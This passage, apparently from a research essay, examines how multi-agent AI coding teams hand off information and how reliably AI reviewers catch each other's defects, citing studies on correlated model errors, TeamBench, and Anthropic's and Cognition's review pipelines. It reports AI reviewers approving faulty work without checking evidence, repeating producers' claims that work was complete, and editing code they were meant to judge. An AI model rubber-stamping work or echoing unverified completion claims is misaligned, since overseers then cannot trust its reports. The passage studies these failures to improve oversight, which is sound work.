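According to Heng, an agent has enough information to always choose a correct action only if, for everything it might see, at least one action is correct in every situation that would look the same to it. A designer can look for two situations that require different actions but would produce the same handoff. For example, if the handoff is the same whether or not the payment provider rejects duplicates, it lacks information the next agent needs.

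An agent can decide correctly without receiving all the available information. In a simulated purchasing project, Heng used a program that added a field to the handoff whenever two situations looked identical but required different decisions. The handoff needed an average of 3.5 of about 12 fields. When the rules changed but the fields didn't, decisions went wrong in 185 of 200 simulations, so a handoff that works today may need a new field after a policy change. The program could check every possible situation, which is rarely feasible in real software.

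The table applies these findings to a team like the one building the payment service. The experiments above and those on reviewers and tests give some support to the individual rules, but no study has tested all of them together.

| Information | Form | Check before an agent relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and shared formats | The original text, with a version number | Confirm that the version is still current |
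| Finished code | A commit identified by its hash | Independent tests or review |
| An intermediate claim | A separate entry with its source and a status of "checked" or "assumed" | Repeat the check from the source, or keep the "assumed" label |
| A reported fault | The input, the result and the requirement it violates | Run the input again |
| Another agent's verdict | Withheld at first, then shown without the agent's name | Record the receiving agent's own verdict first |
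| A limit for the whole team | One record kept by the orchestrator | Refuse any action that would exceed it |
| Conversation and rough notes | Stored for later investigation but not passed on | None |

Version numbers matter because a fact can change after an agent reads it. In tests of a customer-service agent, Heng changed an account detail after the agent read it but before it acted. Software that checked only whether the action was allowed let the agent use the old detail in all 10 cases, while software that also checked whether the detail had changed never did.

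Under these rules, the claim about duplicate requests would enter the team's memory as an assumption, with the date of the old design document. The tester would still have to send a duplicate request, and the agent building the refund service would see that nobody had confirmed the claim. If the test showed two charges, the orchestrator could mark the entry as false and use its record of which agents had received it to find the other work that needs checking.

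## Reviewers that share the producer's model

A reviewer with its own session, its own files and the full specification can still miss the same defect as the producer, because none of these changes the model. Two sessions of one model use the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. If the model tends to overlook what happens when a phone app restarts during a payment, a fresh session will tend to overlook it too. Output varies by chance, so one session sometimes catches what the other missed, but this helps little with a consistent gap in the model's knowledge.

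A model from another company has different weights, but it probably learned from much of the same public code and text. The specification can also mislead any two readers in the same way, including people. Suppose it says that a retry must never create a second transaction, but not whether a request sent after the app restarts counts as a retry. The producer may assume that it doesn't, and reviewers using any company's model may assume the same. Clarifying the specification would then help more than adding another reviewer.

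### Programs that fail together

The classic evidence on shared mistakes comes from human programmers. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs give. The method works best if the programs rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

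Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more inputs. Six versions never failed, and the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. But failures coincided far more often than chance would explain, and on some inputs eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder than others, and the students reported surprisingly similar difficulties.

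*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that programs could fail together even when their faults looked unrelated. It also reports that voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%. Voting therefore helped, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, which would have reduced the rate to about 0.00015% or less.

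Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Even when two programs came from different tools and both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs.

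The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6, and a reviewer with the same misconception would approve it. Some other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

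Voting among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. But voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares programs written by the same model with programs written by different models. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance, so that weak programs would not look alike just because they failed often. For example, if one program fails 4 of 10 tests and another fails 5, they would share 2 failures on average by chance.

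Failures overlapped most among programs written by the same model, but programs by different models still failed together much more often than chance would predict. When five programs voted, mixed groups achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and single-model groups achieved 24%. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so telling a second session to think differently is probably a poor substitute for using another model. Although their errors varied more, mixed groups were correct less often overall (91% against 94%), perhaps because strong models supplied more of the single-model groups.

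### The chance that two reviewers both miss a defect

Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share m of all defects. If their misses are independent, they both miss a share m². The correlation r measures how far the actual figure exceeds this:

r = (P(both miss) − m²) ÷ m(1 − m)

The divisor, m(1 − m), is the variance of a quantity that equals 1 when a reviewer misses a defect and 0 when it finds it. Dividing by it makes r equal to 1 when the reviewers miss exactly the same defects. Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

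P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 30% of defects and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), both miss the same 0.3² = 9% of defects. If r is 0.6, both miss the same 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 21.6%. Out of 100 defects, the first reviewer misses 30, and the second catches 21 of those if r is 0 but only about 8 if r is 0.6.

The formula assumes that the two reviewers are equally good. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the version for unequal miss rates:

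P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose the second reviewer can be either another session of the same model, with a miss rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.6, or a weaker outside model, with a miss rate of 60% and a correlation of 0.2. The same-model pair misses 21.6% of defects, as before. The mixed pair misses slightly more, 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.22, or about 22.5%, because the outside model's greater independence doesn't make up for its higher miss rate.

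The correlation also depends on which defects are in the sample. If half are easy and half are hard, each reviewer might miss 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Even if the reviewers are independent within each half, the share of defects that both miss is (1% + 25%) ÷ 2 = 13%. Since each misses 30% overall, r is (0.13 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or about 0.19. Some correlation therefore appears whenever defects vary in difficulty, and replacing the model won't remove it.

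The formula leaves out false alarms and gives every defect the same weight, so a bug that charges a customer twice counts the same as a misleading comment. Its miss rate also needs to be measured on defects that the producer leaves behind. A reviewer that misses 30% of defects in other people's code may miss more of those left by a producer with the same model, because the producer has already caught the ones that are easy for this model to detect.

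Repeated approvals can create false confidence when the verdicts are highly correlated. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) shows mathematically that if a model's verdicts depend only on the work and on a shared blind spot, any number of them provide no more information about correctness than the blind spot itself does. If 80% of programs are correct and a reviewer approves every correct program and 90% of the faulty ones, one approval raises the chance that a program is correct to about 82%. Five approvals would raise it to about 87% if they were independent, but if all five sessions always give the same verdict, it stays at about 82%. The result doesn't apply to a reviewer that gains outside evidence, for instance by running the program.

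### How much different models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

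Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies and architectures, so better models may not be more independent reviewers. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming study, however, the stronger models had less in common with other models. The two studies measured different things, since the first counted identical wrong answers, whereas programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

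The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they erred together and is not the r in the formula. The figure matters most when people treat agreement as confirmation. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grading model's company, because a shared mistake counted as correct.

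Two 2026 papers found similar overlap in models' errors on legal questions and forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

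Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The standard formula for k correlated votes gives

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who all agreed would almost always have been right. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many items on which people had disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

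Gorbett and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a reviewer from another model family misses different errors. They took 15 open models from five families and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. In this part of the study, they used two kinds of simple trained classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity rather than its written answer.

| Measure | Classifier | Same family | Different families |
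|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between errors | Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Correlation between errors | Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims that both accepted | Mass-mean | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False claims that both accepted | Logistic | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but hardly changed the number of shared errors. This was partly because two families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average and appeared only in mixed pairs. Without them, mixed pairs did as well as same-family pairs with the logistic classifier and about one point better with the other classifier. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs and sets of claims, so a model's company is a poor guide to how useful the model will be as a second reviewer.

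The same study suggests asking both reviewers about a claim and its opposite, which can expose some shared errors even when the right answers are unknown. If both reviewers accept "a retry creates one transaction" and also "a retry creates two", they must have both accepted a false claim. The check misses the shared error if both consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### Song's cross-model study

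Reviewing an agent's work is very different from answering multiple-choice questions or judging short claims. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026), Song had GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash review the 30 artefacts that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced for *Cross-Context Review*, with the same 150 planted errors. Each model reviewed the artefacts with and without the original request. With the four earlier Claude conditions, this made ten conditions and 900 sessions. The analysis excludes 14 failed sessions and the same-session run of uncertain origin.

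| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and artefact | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Artefact only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artefact only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | Artefact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artefact only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and artefact | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
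| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and artefact | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |

The other three Claude conditions scored between 21.7% and 27.1%. None of the outside reviewers differed significantly from the fresh Claude session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap and fast but weak reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the same session.

Song then compared pairs of reviews, counting an error as found if either reviewer reported it. Every reviewer in these pairs saw only the artefact.

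| Pair of reviews | All 30 artefacts | 29 artefacts without a failed session |
|---|---|---|
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) | Not reported |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | Not available | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| One by each | 85 of 150 (56.7%) | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two Claude reviews did (95% interval, 6.7 to 22.0; p = 0.006). Its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only 4.1 points and could be due to chance (interval, −2.1 to 10.3; p = 0.18). Much of the benefit may therefore have come from GPT-5.4's ability to find errors rather than from using two different models. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

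The size of the gain over two Claude reviews depends on which runs are paired. Mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%, so even the worst mixed pair beat the best Claude pair. Claude's counts may be too low because of its English-language reviews in the first run. Song has no record of which directory GPT-5.4 was working in, so he can't rule out that the model had access to the answers, although none of its findings mentioned them.

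These counts also show how correlated the two models' misses were. In the run that Song used for the main comparison, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common, but they shared 65. The formula for unequal miss rates then gives an r of about 0.31, a substantial correlation for models from different companies.

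Song measured overlap as the number of errors that both reviews found divided by the number that at least one found. For the pair above, this was 35 of 85, or 41.2%. The averages across runs were:

| Pair | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two fresh Claude sessions | 52.2% |
| Fresh and same-session Claude | 59.9% |
| Two GPT-5.4 sessions | 59.3% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

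Overlap was lower when the model changed, but not when only Claude's context changed. However, overlap can be low even when the second reviewer adds nothing. If one reviewer finds 50 errors and another finds only 10 of those 50, the overlap is 20%. This may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found the fewest errors, had the lowest overlap with Claude.

Withholding the original request from the reviewer raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. Counting failed sessions as reviews that found nothing changes the differences to gains of 0.9, 2.2 and 0.9 points. These effects are too small and uncertain to justify hiding requirements from a reviewer.

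The type of work seems to matter more. On documents, all six outside conditions (30.1% to 42.1%) scored higher than all four Claude conditions (17.4% to 24.5%). On code, the fresh Claude session scored 40.7%, ahead of GPT-5.4's best result of 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted code errors but raised more false alarms. Each category had only ten artefacts, and Song did not test these differences either.

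An outside model can also report a false defect because of gaps in its own knowledge. Song attributed about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms to such gaps. Most of these were complaints that a feature or tool in the artefact did not exist.

Song also repeated the comparison of pairs using published results from another benchmark, ReaLMistake, whose models date from early 2024. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus changed the share of errors found by only 0.5 points (interval, −1.2 to 2.2). This overall figure combines a gain on responses by GPT-4 and a loss on responses by a Llama 2 model.

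### Separating difference from ability

Song's results seem to conflict with those of Sion and April, whose verifier from another provider detected fewer seeded faults than a fresh session of the producer's model. The outside verifier also never raised either of the two specification gaps that the Claude verifier noticed. But how many errors each outside model can find by itself could explain both outcomes. GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude Opus 4.6 in Song's study, while GPT-5.5 detected fewer than Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Sion and April's.

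Both experiments used planted errors, so neither tested the main reason for using another model as the reviewer, which is to catch mistakes caused by the producer's blind spots.

A better experiment would have each model review its own work and the other's. The miss rates below are invented to show how this design would separate the two effects.

| Reviewer | Defects left by model A | Defects left by model B |
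|---|---|---|
| Model A | Misses 40% | Misses 30% |
| Model B | Misses 50% | Misses 60% |

Model A is the better reviewer, with an average miss rate of 35% against model B's 55%. But each model misses a larger share of its own defects than of the other's. The models miss an average of 50% when reviewing themselves and 40% when reviewing each other, so sharing the producer's model adds 10 points to the miss rate. Each model appears once as reviewer and once as producer in both averages, so the comparison isn't distorted if one model is a better reviewer or leaves defects that are harder to find. If the experiment had used only model A's work, model B would have missed more than model A (50% against 40%), wrongly suggesting that using a different model as reviewer doesn't help.

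The defects would have to be mistakes the producers had really made, confirmed by hidden tests or by people. The reviewers would need the same specification, tools and computing budget, and they would also have to review some correct programs to reveal false alarms. Running each reviewer twice would make it possible to compare one review from each model with two reviews by the better model, which is the choice an organisation faces. The experiment would need several pairs of models, since any two could be unusually alike or different. Song likewise calls for a design that varies the producer, the reviewer and the context independently.

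### One developer's log

Some developers already routinely add a second model. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) examined five weeks of logs and found 51 cases in which Codex, Grok or Gemini had reviewed a change after Claude. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug. One such bug, which Codex and Grok found separately, made the software count a refund twice after a timeout.

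This evidence is anecdotal because there was no control. A second Claude review might have found many of the same bugs, especially as the original reviews ran at medium effort. The 29 cases came from only about ten changes, and one large change accounted for 12 of the cases. Some code also changed between the two reviews, so not every bug was one Claude had missed. Claude itself decided which findings were valid and rejected about a quarter of them.

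The same developer's tests of repeated runs are also small, but more informative about blind spots. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four of its runs, while Claude Sonnet included it in all 80 of its runs. On another change, no model from any company passed.

The article responded to Anthropic's account of how it reviews changes to Claude Code, a process in which every AI reviewer is Claude. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled and the share the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. Anthropic also uses automated tests, human approval for risky changes and gradual releases, so these figures don't show how well the Claude reviewers work on their own.

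## How separated teams perform and what they cost

Most of the experiments so far changed one restriction at a time. TeamBench, which Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, tests a whole team whose roles the operating system enforces. It measures whether dividing the work produces better software, and how often a reviewer approves a faulty program that it had no part in writing. Anthropic and Cognition, two companies that sell coding agents, have also described how separate reviewers work in daily use.

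### How TeamBench works

The benchmark has 851 task templates. Of these, 650 come from bug reports in open-source projects such as Django and NumPy, and 40 cover data science and incident response. Kim and colleagues wrote the other 161 and hid crucial requirements from the producer. A script grades each program with a fixed set of checks. The program passes only if every check succeeds, and its partial score is the share that succeed.

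The planner, producer and reviewer work in separate containers, and the producer sees only a short brief and the planner's messages. The reviewer reads the requirements, the code and the producer's test logs. It cannot run anything, so it depends on test results that the producer chose and recorded.

Kim and colleagues ran the same tasks under five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Reads the requirements | Edits the code | Gives the verdict |
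|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Single agent with the brief | Nobody | The agent | Nobody |
| Full team | Planner and reviewer | Producer | Reviewer |
| Team without a planner | Reviewer | Producer | Reviewer |
| Team without a reviewer | Planner | Producer | Nobody |

### Teams against single agents

Thirteen models attempted 90 of the tasks. Four small open models did badly mainly because they formatted their tool calls incorrectly or ran out of context, so the average pass rates below cover the other nine.

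| Model | Single agent | Single agent with the brief | Team without a planner | Team without a reviewer | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8% | 27.8% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 35.6% | 23.3% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.9% | 14.4% | 27.8% | 25.6% |
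| Average of nine models | 19.5% | 26.5% | 19.8% | 21.2% | 27.3% |

The full team beat the single agent by about 8 points on average, but the results in the second column make the reason uncertain. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.8% of the tasks when given all the requirements and 27.8% when given only the brief. Extra information shouldn't make an agent that much worse, so something else probably went wrong in the single-agent runs. The full team's average lead over a single agent that saw only the brief was less than 1 point.

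Heng found one such problem by reanalysing runs that Kim and colleagues had released. The reanalysis covered 164 combinations of six models and 28 tasks, each with results for all five arrangements. Under the default grading, the full team passed 35.4% and the fully informed single agent 15.9%. However, each run had to end with a sign-off file, which single agents often omitted. When Heng counted runs that failed only for this reason as passes, the team passed 36.0% and the single agent 31.1%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

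The 90-task results already exclude penalties for missing sign-offs, so the cause of Sonnet's low score there is unclear. Crediting the team structure for gains over such a weak baseline would be unwise.

In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues ran Gemini-3 Flash on 155 tasks under all five arrangements and compared partial scores. The full team averaged only 0.5 points more than the single agent and did better on 68 tasks. The team led by 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, but trailed by 7 to 10 points on the three-fifths where the single agent scored highest.

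Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help on tasks that are difficult for a single agent, but some of this pattern would appear by chance. Suppose a single agent and a team each have a 50% chance of solving any given task. The team would solve about half of the tasks the single agent failed, which makes it look better on those tasks, and fail about half of the tasks the single agent solved, which makes it look worse on those. Using one single-agent run to sort the tasks and a second single-agent run to compare with the team would remove this effect.

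Two tasks show how a team can help or harm. One required agents to repair a build that used three programming languages, and the correct file layout appeared only in the requirements. The single agent spent most of its time on the wrong part and scored 45%. The team scored 100% because the planner relayed the correct layout and the reviewer rejected two attempts that broke the build. In the other task, a Django repair, the reviewer asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the producer broke an existing test while trying to add it. The team scored 25%, compared with 33% without a reviewer.

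Dividing the information also meant that some of it was lost. Across 792 runs, the planner's messages contained 79% of the crucial terms from the requirements, but the producer's commands and their results contained only 24%. A producer can follow a requirement without repeating its wording, so the 24% understates how much got through. Even so, the loss is another reason to give the producer the full specification.

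### Why the studies disagree about the reviewer

In the 155-task experiment, removing the reviewer raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. Heng found that removing a reviewer lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. Both results can be true because the studies used different measures, models and tasks.

A reviewer can raise the pass rate while lowering the partial score. Suppose a team attempts three tasks, each of which passes only if the program satisfies all ten checks. Without a reviewer, the programs satisfy 9, 8 and 8 checks, so the average is 83% and no task passes. With a reviewer, the first program improves to 10, but unnecessary rework reduces the others to 7 and 6. The average falls to 77%, while the pass rate rises from zero to one in three.

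The choice of model probably matters more. Kim and colleagues tested only Gemini-3 Flash, which also had a slightly higher pass rate without a reviewer on the 90 tasks. On those tasks, removing the reviewer lowered Haiku's pass rate by 28 points and Sonnet's by 21, but raised GPT-5.4's by 7. Without Haiku and Sonnet, the average drop shrinks from 6 points to less than 1. Heng's average over six models could therefore show a large benefit from the reviewer even if it made little difference to most of them.

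Neither result shows how much the independent judgement itself helped, because a rejection also gives the producer another chance to work on the program. A second attempt without any reviewer might have helped as much.

### How often reviewers approved faulty work

To compare reviewers, Kim and colleagues tried every way of assigning three models to the three roles, on 25 tasks with three runs each. Of the 2,025 runs, 1,083 produced both a verdict and a grade.

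| Reviewer | Faulty programs approved | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49%) | 20 of 305 (7%) |

Before review, 72% of these programs were faulty. Of those the reviewers approved, 57% were still faulty. Rejections were much more reliable, since 95% of the rejected programs were faulty.

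The 49% approval rate for faulty programs excludes the 942 runs that ended without a verdict, often because of a timeout or a software error. Counting those runs as rejections lowers the rate to 22%, which is the relevant figure for a system that releases nothing without an approval. The 49% reflects how well the reviewers judged the work when they gave a verdict. On a subset of tasks whose grading the researchers had audited, the rate was 39%.

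Kim and colleagues examined the 384 false approvals. Haiku often approved work without looking at the evidence, and Gemini-3 Flash often repeated the producer's claim that the work was complete. In other cases, the reviewer tried to edit the code instead of judging it. Separate containers can prevent the edits but can't make a reviewer examine the evidence.

People did no better in a small study with the same division of roles. In all 11 sessions with three-person teams, the reviewer approved the work, though none of the programs passed every check when the researchers graded them later. The typical program met 83% of the checks, and a few may have failed only because the later test environment differed. In another 17 sessions, a person reviewed the work of two agents. These sessions took a median of three minutes, and the reviewer approved the work in 16 of them, although only 4 programs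 passed.

A well-equipped reviewer would probably achieve better rates today, because all three companies have since released stronger models and TeamBench's reviewers could not run the code. A reviewer with its own copy of the program could check a claim about retries by sending the same payment twice.

### Prompted and enforced roles

Kim and colleagues also compared containers with roles that existed only in the prompt. The pass rates were 42.7% with prompts alone and 40.5% with containers, a difference well within chance. Containers reduced the reviewers' attempts to edit code from 256 to 72.

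The overall rate of role violations hardly changed, at 6.4% of turns with prompts and 6.2% with containers. Producers took on the planner's role more often with containers, 416 times compared with 261 with prompts. This may be because a producer that can't see the requirements has to fill the gaps itself. A producer that plans threatens independent review much less than a reviewer that repairs the code and then approves it, so enforcement can be worthwhile even if the pass rate stays the same.

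### Comparing equal budgets

A team usually generates more text than a single agent because several agents read the task, send messages and respond to reviews. Heng notes that the TeamBench arrangements differ in computing budget as well as structure, so the results can't show which caused a gain.

Suppose a single agent uses 100,000 tokens on a task and a team uses 200,000. A fair comparison would give the single agent another 100,000 tokens to test its program or start again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and a reliable test can identify the better program, two independent attempts give the single agent a 1 − 0.7² = 51% chance of success. A team that succeeded 45% of the time would do much better than one attempt but worse than a single agent with the same token budget.

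The comparison must count everything the team used, including planning, rejected attempts and repeated reviews. If the team mixes cheap and expensive models, the comparison should match total cost instead of token count. The table shows four of TeamBench's 27 combinations.

| Planner | Producer | Reviewer | Passed | Cost of 75 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.7% | $20.52 |
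| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7% | $39.58 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7% | $10.98 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Mini | 18.7% | $2.09 |

In a team that used only GPT-5.4 Mini, replacing the reviewer with Haiku made the runs about five times as expensive and produced three more passes out of 75. That gain could easily be due to chance, since the ranking of the 27 combinations changed greatly between repetitions. Despite the higher cost, Haiku approved faulty work more often than GPT-5.4 Mini did.

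Studies that control the budget more closely have found little advantage for teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues' study of team structures gave single agents and teams equal computing budgets. The best kind of team solved about 1 percentage point more of the tasks than single agents did. In Heng's runs on three TeamBench tasks, a "budget-matched" single agent averaged a partial score of 87%, and an ordinary team averaged 82%. Neither passed all the checks in any of its 15 runs. Heng treats the single agent only as a reference point and does not say that the two used equal numbers of tokens.

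A single agent with the same budget is most likely to match a team when it can see all the requirements, fit the work into its context and test the result reliably. A team has a clearer advantage when no single agent is allowed to hold all the information or permissions. More planning doesn't necessarily help a single agent. On 28 TeamBench tasks, a single Gemini-3 Flash agent had a partial score of 70% with ordinary instructions and 64% when Kim and colleagues told it to plan first, while the full team scored 75%.

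These comparisons measure how much work gets done, but a separate reviewer is mainly there to stop faulty work. A team that solves no more tasks than a single agent may still be worth its cost if it releases fewer faulty programs. To test this, researchers would have to compare teams and single agents at equal budgets, measuring how often each approves faulty programs and rejects correct ones, as well as their pass rates. Both types of error matter because a strict reviewer can also stop good work. Sion and April's two-phase verifier detected the most faults but also blocked some correct programs.

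### Code review at Anthropic

Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes a process that combines several forms of separation. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and each change goes through these stages:

1. Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
2. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each reported bug, and the system ranks those that survive by severity. A separate review covers security.
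3. A classifier decides from the level of risk whether nobody, one person or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always need a person.
4. Automated checks run again on the combined code before the merge.
5. Anthropic's employees use the change first, and the company then releases it gradually. The team can switch off or reverse a faulty change.

Several agents searching in parallel can find more bugs than one, and the vote removes false alarms. But the vote can't recover a bug that every searcher missed, and it may discard a real one that only one agent understood.

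The share of merged changes that the team reversed fell by more than 40% between June and September 2026, but the number of reversals may still have grown because merged changes more than doubled. For example, reversing 5% of 1,000 merged changes would mean 50 reversals, and reversing 3% of 2,000 would mean 60.

These figures also don't separate the effect of the fresh context or the separate reviewers from that of the other safeguards, and the models may have improved over those months. The share of reversals could also have fallen because the team made smaller changes or repaired more faulty ones instead of reversing them. To isolate the effect of separation, Anthropic could randomly assign changes to review in either the producer's session or a fresh one, keep everything else the same, and compare how many defects reach users.

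Anthropic has published two other figures with similar limits. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its multi-agent reviewer. More comments don't necessarily mean that the reviewer found more real bugs. The announcement also calls the reviewer more thorough and more expensive than Anthropic's earlier tool. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports that a separate grader raised success at generating structured files by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop. The grader also worked from a written rubric, so the gain may have come from clearer criteria or from the extra computation.

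Osmani also explains why tests can be cheaper than repeated reviews. An agent uses tokens to write a test, but the test then runs as ordinary software as often as needed. For the payment service, a useful test would be based on the rule that repeating a request has the same effect as sending it once, and software would then generate thousands of requests to look for a counterexample. The producer would no longer choose every example, though someone else should still write the rule.

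How a company improves its reviewer can affect the reviewer's independence. Anthropic lets customers rate each comment as useful or wrong and uses the ratings to tune its commercial reviewer. A developer in a hurry might mark a correct but inconvenient finding as wrong, which could gradually make the reviewer more lenient. For its own code, according to paddo, Anthropic turns each past incident into a test case and accepts a change to the reviewer only if the reviewer scores better on those cases. This is a better safeguard because the score depends on faults that caused real problems.

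### Cognition's clean-context reviewer

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, runs a separate agent to review Devin's changes. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per change, about 58% of them severe. Yan says the review works best when the two agents share no context beforehand.

Yan gives two reasons why a separate reviewer can help. A model that has worked for hours has a long context and may overlook details, whereas the reviewer starts with only the change and looks up whatever else it needs. A reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions can also question something the user requested by mistake, such as an insecure design.

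The second reason seems to conflict with the evidence that reviewers need the specification. A reviewer can find a security hole or a crash without knowing what the user asked for, but it can't reliably notice that a required feature is missing. In Cognition's system, the producer supplies this context after the review by comparing the findings with the user's instructions and deciding which findings to act on. According to Yan, this step prevents endless loops and work the user didn't request.

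It also brings back some self-validation, because the producer can dismiss a correct finding for the same reason that it made the mistake. For example, the reviewer might report that a retry creates a second payment, and the producer might reply that the app filters out duplicate requests. Unless somebody checks that claim, the finding is dropped. Sion and April's arrangement is safer because a person can settle such disputes.

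Cognition sells the reviewer its figures describe, and Yan doesn't report how many findings were false alarms or how many bugs a review in the same session would have found. The figures show that a separate review can find bugs worth catching in an agent's work, but not how many of them the reviewer would have missed without a clean context.

### Reviews that do not end

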